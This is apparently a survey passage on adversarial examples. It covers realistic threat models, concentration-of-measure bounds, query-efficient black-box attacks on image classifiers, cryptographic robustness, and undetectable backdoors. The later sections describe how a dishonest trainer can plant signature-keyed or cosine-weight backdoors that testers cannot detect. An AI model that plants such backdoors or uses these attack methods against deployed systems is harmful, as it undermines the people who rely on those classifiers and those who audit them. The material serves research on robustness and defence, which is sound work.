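Other researchers doubted that the standard attacker resembled any real one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) identified well over fifty papers on defences against an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because the viewers don't mind, and someone who wants a self-driving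 car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

They object mainly to the distance limit, which they consider unrealistic, rather than to how much attackers know. They do ask researchers to state what the attacker knows, and they list a cap on queries among the possible rules.

Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry, summarized the objection about knowledge as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that an outsider normally can't see a network intrusion detector's gradients or query it. The practical attacks in that setting are blind changes, made without gradients or queries.

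That is good evidence about attackers who have easier options, but weaker evidence about what they would do if defenders removed those options. Assuming that attackers have full knowledge is still right for a guarantee that must hold even after a leak, but it is a poor way to estimate how often attacks will succeed today.

### Concentration of measure

Some theorists suspected that no training method could stop the unbounded attacker. Their argument relied on concentration of measure, the tendency of random points in many dimensions to crowd together.

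In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will probably be within 100 of 5,000, and it has only about a 1% chance of reaching 5,117. If a classifier takes each sequence of tosses as an input and errs only on those with at least 5,117 heads, its risk is about 1%. But half of all sequences have at least 5,000 heads, so an attacker can turn any of them into an error by changing at most 117 tosses, just over 1% of the input. With up to 234 changes, the attacker can do this to about 99% of sequences.

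Gathering the errors at one extreme like this is about the best a classifier can do, because spreading them out would put them closer to more inputs. Diochnos and colleagues proved the general result. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) summarises it as follows: changing on the order of √n of n random bits can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. Researchers later derived efficient attacks from concentration as well.

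### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on artificial data. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on. A simple boundary at radius 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and with that boundary no change smaller than 0.15 can cause an error.

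In 500 dimensions, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with gradient steps that stayed on the inner sphere, so the true label never changed. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Since the distance to the nearest error found varied little from point to point, adversarial risk on the inner sphere was near 1/2 at ε = 0.18.

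They also trained a simpler network whose errors they could calculate. It rotates the input to get coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀, computes Σ αᵢzᵢ², and answers "outer sphere" if the result exceeds 1. It is perfect only if every αᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, every αᵢ was in that range. With one million, 325 of the 500 were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (Głuch and Urbanke attribute the distance of 0.18 to this network too, but the original paper reports it for the other one.)

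The network can be this accurate with so many wrong αᵢ because a typical point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the values that are too high cancel out those that are too low. An attacker who knows the αᵢ can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards an axis where αᵢ is above 1. Finding a single error by submitting random points would take about 10²⁰ queries.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this data. If d is the number of dimensions and δ the error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

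Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) / √d

With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this distance is 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The trained networks came close to this limit even though their designs were very different, so on this data the way to make them more robust was to make them more accurate.

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, derived another bound for the same spheres. If a classifier has risk δ and its adversarial risk may be at most η, the largest change it can withstand is

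ε ≤ O(log(η/δ) / d)

They reasoned that when the errors form a cap on the sphere, extending the cap by ε in every direction multiplies its size by about (1 + ε)ᵈ. A classifier's risk must therefore shrink exponentially with d if it is to withstand changes comparable to the gap between the spheres. In hundreds of dimensions, no realistic test set could confirm a risk that low.

However, the growth factor is accurate only for extremely small caps. For δ = 1%, η = 1/2 and d = 500, log(η/δ)/d is about 0.008, but a cap containing 1% of the sphere is more than 0.10 away from half of all points. The mismatch grows with √d, so the constant hidden in the O notation can't explain it. The limit from Gilmer and colleagues is therefore the one to use at ordinary error rates. Their limit also implies that withstanding changes of a fixed size requires exponentially small risk.

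The spheres later became a test case for lower bounds on queries.

### Whether real images behave like spheres

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether the same geometry could explain errors on handwritten digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. They also constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the data but was 6.59 away on average. So the geometry of the digits allows classifiers that are about as accurate and far more robust.

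Digits, unlike the spheres, vary much more in some directions than in others. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) makes the related point that a robust classifier can exist if each class is concentrated in a small region. In its example, on a sphere in 100 dimensions, a classifier can be quite robust when both classes are concentrated, but when only one is, a change of 0.1 can push every point in that class into the other.

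Even the two spheres can be classified robustly. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses these distances and a modest amount of data to build a classifier that makes almost no errors, with or without an attacker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

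### Learning robust classifiers in 2026

A robust classifier may exist even though no training method can find it. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the label equals one of the first two bits of the input. Those two bits always match in ordinary data, so no amount of that data can show which bit determines the label. Once an attacker flips one of them, the two possible rules give different labels, and any classifier must be wrong under one of the rules. They extend this argument to show that, without assumptions about the data, no non-trivial family of classifiers can be learned efficiently in a way that withstands even one changed bit.

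Theorists therefore assume a particular distribution. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026), Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan assume that the inputs are Gaussian. They measure robustness by the probability that an input lies within distance r of the classifier's boundary, and consider classifiers for which this probability is at most Kr for every r. A small K means that few inputs are near the boundary.

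An older method, fitting a polynomial to the labels, could already match the accuracy of the best such classifier, but the classifier it produced might not itself be robust. Lange and colleagues' algorithm comes within any chosen margin ε of the best accuracy (ε is not a distance here) and keeps the probability that an input lies near the boundary on the order of Kr.

Their polynomial Q(x, a) has an extra variable, a, for distance. Q(x, r) is meant to be an upper bound on the polynomial's values within distance r of x, and Q(x, −r) a lower bound. Calculating the exact extremes is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead requires Q to rise at least as fast when a increases as it can when x moves by the same amount. This is enough to make the bounds approximately valid. The algorithm then searches for a polynomial that fits the labels and keeps the two bounds close together on average.

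When Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly d to the power K²/ε². This is polynomial in d for fixed K and ε, but it can be far too slow in practice. With 500 dimensions, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm would take about 10²⁷⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Lower bounds for a broad class of learning algorithms suggest that large improvements are unlikely at this level of generality.

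In practice, the two main approaches are still adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Lange and colleagues note that adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack the defender anticipated, and that enough smoothing to remove small pockets of error can introduce many new errors when the decision boundary isn't flat. They write that robustness of this kind "remains far from reach" for modern large-scale systems.

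## From 2017: How many queries attacks on image classifiers need

The attacks of 2013 to 2017 followed the network's gradient, which an outsider can't compute directly if the provider keeps the weights secret. From 2017, researchers showed that an outsider can estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs, and later that a rough estimate is enough.

Most of these papers test attacks on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder and usually take more queries.

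### Measuring the gradient one pixel at a time

Suppose the classifier returns its scores. Let L(x) be the gap between the original label's score and the highest score of any other label, so that the label changes when L falls below zero. To measure how L depends on coordinate i, which is one colour value of one pixel, the attacker raises it by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the answers:

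∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is the direction in which only coordinate i changes. The formula follows from writing L as a series in h, with L′, L″ and L‴ for its successive derivatives along that coordinate:

L(x ± heᵢ) = L(x) ± hL′ + h²L″/2 ± h³L‴/6 + …

Subtracting one version from the other cancels L(x) and the h² term. Dividing by 2h then gives L′ with an error of about h²L‴/6, which is tiny when h is small.

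Estimating the gradient takes two queries per coordinate. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attack with 100 gradient steps would need more than 50 million.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the slope along 128 randomly chosen coordinates at a time instead of computing the full gradient. It adjusts those coordinates, then picks another 128. For ImageNet, it also restricts the change to a 32-by-32 colour pattern enlarged to the size of the photograph, so the attacker has to choose 3,072 numbers instead of 268,203.

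The ZOO paper tested untargeted attacks on 150 photographs against Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. The attack fooled the network on 88.9% of them, using at most 192,000 slope estimates per image. These took 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. ZOO tries to keep the change to the image small rather than within a fixed ε. Its changes were about three times as large, in straight-line distance, as those of a white-box attack that succeeded every time.

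Targeted attacks could need far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel that had resisted their untargeted attack and tried to make the classifier label it "grand piano". They first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) changed all the pixels at once, using the estimate from random directions described earlier. Their attacker queried the classifier twice for each direction, once with faint random noise added to the image and once with the same noise subtracted.

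The attack estimated each gradient from 50 noisy copies of the image. In 268,203 dimensions, an estimate from so few copies points only slightly towards the true gradient. But the attacker can make thousands of these estimates with the queries needed to compute one full gradient, and the small gains from many steps add up.

Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 that could change each colour value by at most ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all scores available, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only the top label and its score, the success rate was 93.6% and the median was 49,624 queries.

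When the attacker could see only the top label, the median rose to 2.7 million queries. Without a score, the attacker had to measure how often the desired label remained the top label after small random changes to the image. Each measurement took 50 queries, and estimating one gradient took at least 50 measurements, or 2,500 queries.

### Priors and sign bits

Estimates from random directions ignore any relation between neighbouring pixels. In 2019, Ilyas's group added priors, which are assumptions about what the gradient probably looks like. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Their method, Bandits, therefore estimates one value for each tile of the image and starts each estimate from the previous one.

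Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, also simplified the task: the attacker needs to know only whether to move each coordinate up or down. For small changes, L is nearly linear in the image, so if each coordinate can move by at most ε, the best change moves every coordinate by the full ε.

Their attack, SignHunter, starts with a guess at all the signs. It flips them all and keeps the flip unless it weakens the attack, then does the same with each half, each quarter, and so on. If all slopes are equally steep and the guess is right about one half of the coordinates and wrong about the other, SignHunter needs three queries to correct every sign, while testing coordinates one by one would take 268,204.

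The attacker doesn't need all the gradient's signs. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's tests, getting the signs right for the 30% of coordinates with the steepest slopes was enough to fool networks on about 70% of images. They cite a proof that recovering all n signs takes at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries, even if each answer reveals how many signs are wrong. For a 299-by-299 image, that is about 14,900 queries. SignHunter fooled Inception-v3 with an average of 579 queries, so the minimum needed to recover every sign is not a lower bound for attacking the classifier.

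### Random search

Some attacks don't estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, with every colour value moved up or down by ε. Each later query changes one randomly placed square, and the attacker keeps the change if L falls. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.

Square Attack uses stripes and squares because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that networks built from convolutional filters, which process small patches of an image, are especially sensitive to them. In untargeted attacks on several ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter. It compares scores without measuring the gradient, so defences that hide the gradient don't stop the attack.

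The table gives the early results for Inception-v3. All the attacks used ε = 0.05 except ZOO, which had no fixed limit. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly measured the last three rows with a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Answers used | Label wanted | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Scores | Any wrong label | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| Random directions (2018) | Scores | Chosen label | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
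| Random directions (2018) | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 93.6% | Median 49,624 |
| Random directions (2018) | Top label | Chosen label | 90% | Median 2,700,000 |
| Random directions (2018) | Scores | Any wrong label | 74% | Mean 1,536 |
| Bandits (2019) | Scores | Any wrong label | 93% | Mean 1,010 |
| SignHunter (2019) | Scores | Any wrong label | 98% | Mean 579 |

These figures are now history, far above the dozens of queries that *Random Logit Scaling* reports for the strongest score-based attacks.

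### Attacks that use only labels

Label-only attacks usually move a wrongly labelled image towards the original. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced this approach in 2018 with Boundary Attack, which alternates these moves with steps along the boundary where the label changes.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) improved on this by estimating which way the boundary faces. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes the method, the attacker first adds noise to the original image until the label changes, then uses binary search to find a point on the boundary between the original and noisy images. Small random steps from that point land on both sides of the boundary. The attacker adds up the steps that get the wrong label and subtracts the others, which gives a direction that leads away from the original label. The attacker moves in that direction, searches again for a boundary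 point closer to the original image, and repeats.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks. Papers on such attacks often fix the number of queries and report how small a change to the image the attack achieves. *Back in Black*, for example, compares attacks by the median size of this change. Readers can't work out from that median how many queries an attacker needs for a given ε.

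*GuidedRay*, from September 2026, compares the success rates of several label-only attacks at fixed values of ε, including HopSkipJump, Bounce and RayS. Bounce uses the geometry of the boundary to speed up the search. RayS considers only directions in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, and uses binary search to find how far the image must move in each direction before the label changes.

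In a targeted attack, most such directions never reach the desired label. The new attack, also named GuidedRay, therefore starts with a photograph that the classifier already gives that label. The attacker rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the photograph, then records whether each colour value is higher or lower than in the original image. These differences give a direction to try. The attacker queries a single point along it and abandons the direction if that point doesn't get the desired label.

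On ImageNet, directions based on photographs of the desired class could reach that label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for photographs of other classes. GuidedRay then uses the same search as RayS to improve the first direction that works.

The table shows the success rates of targeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
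| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |

On ImageNet, at ε = 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump on 35.5% and RayS on none. Giving GuidedRay 30 photographs of the desired class instead of one raised its success rate to 77.4% with the same query limit, so the number of queries an attack needs depends on which images the attacker already has. The 2.7 million queries from 2018 are not directly comparable with these results, because that attack targeted a different network and could change each colour value by only a quarter as much.

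### Success at each query budget

A curve of success rate against query budget gives more information than an average, because which attack is better can depend on the budget. In the CIFAR-10 results, RayS does better than Bounce with 1,000 queries and much worse with 5,000.

Average query counts can also hide failures when they cover only successful attacks. Among attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries, the median was nearly the same for RayS (1,302 queries) and GuidedRay (1,299.5), but RayS succeeded on 38.9% of the images and GuidedRay on 81.0%.

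An attack can lower its average query count by failing on hard images. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also tested untargeted attacks on ImageNet that limited the straight-line distance. ZO-SignSGD, which uses only the signs of an estimated gradient, had the lowest average over successful attacks, 931 queries, but succeeded on only 48% of images. Bandits averaged 1,636 and succeeded on 89%. If each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the averages become about 5,650 for ZO-SignSGD and 2,560 for Bandits. These averages still depend on the budget, since doubling it would double the penalty for each failure.

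*GuidedRay* also summarises each curve by its average height up to 5,000 queries and by the number of queries needed to reach a chosen success rate. On CIFAR-10, the average height is 0.55 for GuidedRay and 0.34 for Bounce, the best of the older attacks on this measure. GuidedRay reaches a 20% success rate with 640 queries, and RayS, the next fastest, needs 1,329.

For a given classifier and set of images, the best possible attacker's success rate at each query budget lies between the highest rate measured at that budget and the unbounded attacker's success rate.

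An attack can have a low success rate because there are few adversarial examples near the images or because there are many that it doesn't find. Either could explain why GuidedRay, with 5,000 queries, succeeded on only 5.7% of images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Comparing this result with a white-box attack on the same network, with the same target labels and ε, would help distinguish the two explanations.

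Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran an untargeted black-box attack, SignHunter, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from a public challenge set by Mądry's research group. With up to 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter reduced the network's accuracy to 47.2%. The strongest white-box attack listed at the time reduced it to 44.7%. Compared with that attack, hiding the weights protected at most a few percent of images from an attacker with 5,000 queries.

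### Transfer attacks

An attacker who already has a good substitute model may need no queries before submitting the final image. But in the CIFAR-10 challenge, the best transfer attack left the network with 63.4% accuracy, about 16 percentage points more than SignHunter, which used an average of 569 queries per successful attack.

Chen and colleagues' ZOO paper also compared its query-based attack with transfer attacks, which are built on a substitute model. Each substitute had the same architecture as its target and was trained on the target's answers. On CIFAR-10, two methods of attacking the substitute produced untargeted transfer rates of 76.1% and 25.3%. Their targeted transfer rates were 11.5% and 5.3%, while ZOO succeeded on at least 96.8% of targeted attempts. The method with the higher transfer rates had a looser distance limit and made larger changes to the images, which accounts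 for some of its advantage over the other method.

Another ImageNet network had been trained to resist transfer attacks. Its error rate was 24.2% on ordinary images and 33.4% under the strongest transfer attack tested. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked it on a different sample of images, where its error rate before the attack was 26.7%. Their attack raised this to 40.6% with 20 queries per image and to 90.8% with 1,000. Resistance to transfer attacks was therefore a poor predictor of resistance to an attacker who can make queries.

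Transfer attacks need resources that a query count leaves out. Training a substitute may require queries to the target for labels, which the attacker can spread over many later attacks. Training also takes computing time, which Andriushchenko and colleagues note can be considerable for ImageNet. Some attacks combine both approaches by using a substitute to choose their queries. *GuidedRay* excludes these from its comparison because they need extra resources, so its curves don't show what an attacker with a good substitute could do.

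### When more queries don't help

An attack can fail because it doesn't suit the classifier. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (July 2026) tested several of these attacks on cybersecurity classifiers. One classifier detected phishing links from 48 features using XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They measured this classifier's average accuracy as ε rose from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature.

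The average accuracy was 98% under their version of ZOO, almost the same as without an attack, and 36% under Square Attack. ZOO was the weaker attack even though it used about 980 queries per input at each value of ε, compared with 150 for Square Attack. On a set of network traffic records, the average accuracy was 89% under ZOO and 30% under Square Attack.

ZOO fails here because a decision tree gives the same output for every input within a region. A small change usually stays inside that region, so ZOO's two queries return the same score and the estimated slope is zero. Square Attack makes larger changes that can cross into another region, and it needs only to check whether the score improved.

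Rajhans and Khawarev also let ZOO take more steps against the phishing detector. Average accuracy was 92% with both 20 and 200 steps. But 150 queries of a different kind had already defeated the detector on most inputs at the larger values of ε, so the ZOO result alone could mislead a defender into thinking that extra queries don't help an attacker.

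## From 2018: Attackers limited in computing time

Most of today's encryption works because nobody knows how to find the key in a realistic time, even though someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every key. From 2018, researchers asked whether a classifier could be safe in the same way, with adversarial examples that exist but take too long to find. Following cryptography, they mostly considered attackers who run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

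### Finding errors one feature at a time

When an input has n independent features, concentration of measure puts most inputs within roughly √n changed features of an error, unless the classifier is extremely accurate. This bound counts the changed features, however large each change is. Concentration of measure doesn't provide a way to find the error, but *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gave an early polynomial-time method for doing so, which means that limiting attackers to polynomial time doesn't prevent these attacks in this setting.

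Their attacker must be able to query the classifier, draw ordinary inputs at random, and look up the true label of any input, but doesn't need the classifier's code. The true labels matter because an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input.

The attacker goes through the features in order. At each one, they estimate the chance that the classifier would get the input wrong if all the later features were random, by filling in those features at random many times and checking how often it errs. They change the feature only if the best value would raise this chance by at least a small amount λ, or if the existing value would lower it by at least λ.

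The attacker's changes never lower the chance. Each feature left alone moves it by less than λ, and these small movements largely cancel out. After the last feature the chance must be either 0 or 1, and it is usually 1. With λ around 1/√n, the attacker changes on the order of √n features.

The attack also gives an upper bound on query complexity. Estimating a probability to within 1/√n takes on the order of n random completions, so going through all n features takes on the order of n² queries. For an input with 10,000 features, n² is 100 million.

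If the classifier's risk is μ and the attacker wants to succeed on a fraction ρ of inputs, the proof allows an average of

(2/μ) · √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes. For 10,000 coin tosses, a risk of 10% and ρ = 1/2, this is about 2,350 tosses. With a risk of 1% the formula gives more than 10,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though 117 changes are enough in principle.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) closed this gap in *Computational Concentration of Measure* by judging each change by ratio instead of by difference. If the chance of an error is 0.1%, the earlier attacker doesn't react to a drop to zero because the difference is too small, even though no later change can then cause an error. An attacker who uses ratios does react. This reduces the number of changes to the order of √(n ln(1/(μδ))), where δ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. No attacker can improve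 on this by more than a constant factor. For the coin tosses, with a risk of 1% and δ = 1/2, the formula gives about 230 changes, ignoring the constant.

The running time still grows with 1/μ, because the attacker has to see some errors among the random completions. At a risk of 10⁻²⁰, like that of the simpler network trained on the concentric spheres, this attack would take too long to run.

Simpler attacks can fail badly where this one works. For example, an attacker who needs 100 more heads and reverses 100 randomly chosen tosses succeeds only if all 100 were tails, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Etesami and colleagues use boundaries with a random orientation to prove that attackers need exponentially many queries if they fix all their queries in advance, or if they query only points as close to the original input as the final adversarial input must be. In the successful attack,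 queries depend on earlier answers, and many are far from the original input because a random completion changes about half of the remaining tosses.

These results assume independent features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, and Etesami and colleagues say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech. They did extend the result to Gaussian inputs, with distance measured as the sum of the changes.

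### Signing the inputs

Garg and colleagues got a positive answer by using inputs whose features depend on one another. They define security through a game, as cryptographers do. A challenger trains a classifier on random examples, then draws a new input x with label y and gives both to the attacker. The attacker may query the classifier and draw more examples, and must return an input x′ that differs from x in at most b bits. The attacker wins if the classifier labels x′ as anything other than y.

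The classifier may also reject an input as suspicious, and an attacker whose altered input is rejected loses. Rejecting an unchanged x counts as an error, so a classifier can't win by rejecting everything. The adversarial risk is an attacker's best chance of winning with unlimited computing time, and the computational risk is the best chance when attackers are limited to polynomial time.

The construction starts from any classifier f that has a small risk α but that small changes can fool. It adds digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but nobody should be able to sign a new message in a realistic time without the signing key. The construction has three steps:

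1. **Sign each input.** Every input x arrives with a signature of x. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if it is invalid, and otherwise returns f(x).
2. **Attach the verification key.** The classifier needs this key, but a learning algorithm is supposed to receive nothing except examples. Each input therefore gets its own fresh pair of keys and carries its verification key with it. The signing key stays secret.
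3. **Protect the verification key.** The attacker could now swap in a key of their own and sign anything. To prevent this, an error-correcting code spreads the verification key over many bits, so that the classifier can recover the original even if a fixed fraction of those bits is wrong.

Suppose the encoded key has 100,000 bits, the code can repair 10,000 changed bits, a signature has 500 bits, and changing 20 bits of x is enough to fool f. An attacker with unlimited computing power changes those 20 bits, tries every possible signature until one is valid, and writes it in. This takes at most 520 changes. A time-limited attacker who may change 10,000 bits can't replace the key or forge a signature, so they win hardly more often than f errs on ordinary inputs. In the theorem, x has a fixed length while the encoded key can grow, so a time-limited attacker can lose even when allowed to change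 every bit of x.

The attack on independent features fails here because the signature depends on both x and the key. Random completions would almost never have a valid signature, so the attacker would learn nothing about which changes help.

One drawback of this protection is that a single flipped bit in x or its signature will normally make the classifier reject the input, which counts as a defeat for the attacker in the game. The protection also assumes that attackers start from an input someone else signed. A spammer who writes the whole message could generate their own keys.

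### When the classifier must answer

A car can't refuse to classify a traffic sign, so Garg and colleagues built a second task in which the classifier always returns a label, 0 or 1. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and many copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature of the message if the correct label is 1, and a random string that isn't a valid signature if the correct label is 0. The classifier returns 1 if at least one copy is valid.

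An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, because spoiling every copy takes more changes than the limit allows. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging only one signature, but a time-limited attacker can't do even that, so the computational risk is close to 0. An unlimited attacker can forge a signature for every input labelled 0. These make up half of all inputs, so the adversarial risk is at least 1/2, which is no better than random guessing.

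Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If unlimited attackers do noticeably better than time-limited ones against some classifier, then NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, contains problems that are hard on average. The proof assumes efficient algorithms for learning, generating examples and checking distances.

Anyone can quickly check a proposed adversarial example by measuring its distance from the original input and running the classifier. Suppose unlimited attackers succeed on 50% of inputs and time-limited ones on 10%. In a large batch of inputs, adversarial examples almost always exist for at least 30%, but a time-limited attacker can't reliably find that many. If the attacker has to do this for many batches, the chance of succeeding on all of them is negligible. So if every problem in NP were easy to solve, no classifier could gain anything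 from limits on the attacker's computing time.

One objection is that nobody needs to classify inputs that carry their own signatures. Garg and colleagues accept that their task is constructed, but reply that before their work there was no proof that computational hardness could help a classifier at all. They add that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so a similar gap might exist in more natural tasks. This is a reason to look for such a gap, but it doesn't show that image classifiers have one. Gradient attacks quickly find errors in ordinary image classifiers, so any protection from computational hardness would have to be designed into them.

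### Backdoors that need a key

Signatures can also give one attacker a power that nobody else has. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to change the classifier's decision on any application, and sells applicants advice on which few digits to alter.

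In one version, the company adds a signature check to a finished classifier. The check treats some bits of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the label specified by one particular bit; otherwise, it classifies the input as before. Anyone with the signing key can get any label for any application by changing at most the signature and that bit.

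A tester who can only make queries can measure the classifier's accuracy and find any weaknesses that the original already had. But in polynomial time they can't find an input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ, because that input would contain a forged signature. Reading the code doesn't help them find one either, though they may notice the signature check and realize that there is a backdoor. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help, since a signature on one message is useless for another.

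Even if the original classifier had no adversarial examples, every input to the backdoored version has one, but only the key holder can find it in a realistic amount of time. A time-limited tester therefore can't establish that a classifier is robust through queries alone.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from testers who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to classifiers that return the sign of a weighted sum of cosines,

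Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the entries of gᵢ and x in pairs and adds the results. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random. A dishonest one picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign, and the label flips. Telling these gᵢ from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, on which much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies.

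This backdoor is easier to steal than the one with signatures, because anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get s. It also applies only to networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights come from a known distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, so it doesn't cover pre-trained networks.

Randomised smoothing can disable a backdoor if the noise is larger than the input change that triggers it. But a trainer who knows the amount of noise in advance can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

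A backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that attackers who don't know s can efficiently outperform the cosine backdoor. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, but in a different kind of attack, which looks for two distinct inputs with almost the same output. It works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The trainer chooses the matrix so that adding a secret vector to any input hardly changes the output. If the compression is strong, even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell this matrix from one sampled honestly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find comparable pairs in polynomial time, although exhaustive search would find them.

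Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, which are just as hard to find. This partly answers the objection that computational hardness helps only in artificial tasks, because random compression is a common way to shrink data. The result does not show that wrong labels are hard to find, and it requires the later layers to roughly preserve distances, which many networks don't do.

### Time limits and query limits

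Before presenting their signature-based backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler one that uses a checksum. The trainer divides the bits of the input into groups and secretly decides, for each group, whether the number of ones should be odd or even. The backdoor opens only if every group matches. With 60 groups, each query opens it with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, so a million queries have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of opening it, however much computing the attacker does between them. But anyone who reads the code can see which groups should be odd.

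The table compares attackers who have no key and want to open the two backdoors.

| Attacker | Checksum | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Few queries, unlimited computing, no code | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Has the code, limited computing time | Succeeds | Almost certainly fails |
| Has the code, unlimited computing | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A guarantee against attackers with q queries and unlimited computing power also covers attackers who have only query access and time for at most q steps, but a guarantee against attackers with limited computing time may not cover those limited only in queries. In the task where the classifier must always answer, each input carries its verification key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature without any queries.

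Publishing a classifier's code can remove the protection of a query limit, as it does with the checksum. But publishing the classifier that Garg and colleagues built would not help a time-limited attacker forge a signature, because its code contains no secrets. Its guarantee does require the signing keys to stay secret, and it assumes that signatures are hard to forge, which nobody has proved. Lower bounds on queries can be proved without such assumptions.

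### Attackers and defenders with different budgets

So far only the attacker's computing time has been limited. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, limited both sides and dropped the limit on distance. Their attacker may send any inputs that the defender can't tell from ordinary ones. They proved that every classification task that someone can learn has at least one of the following:

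- a defence, which is a classifier with a test that notices any attack the classifier doesn't mostly answer correctly
- a transferable attack, whose inputs look ordinary and fool every defender within a given budget
- a watermark, which lets the trainer produce ordinary-looking inputs that people who took the classifier get wrong and people who trained their own can get right

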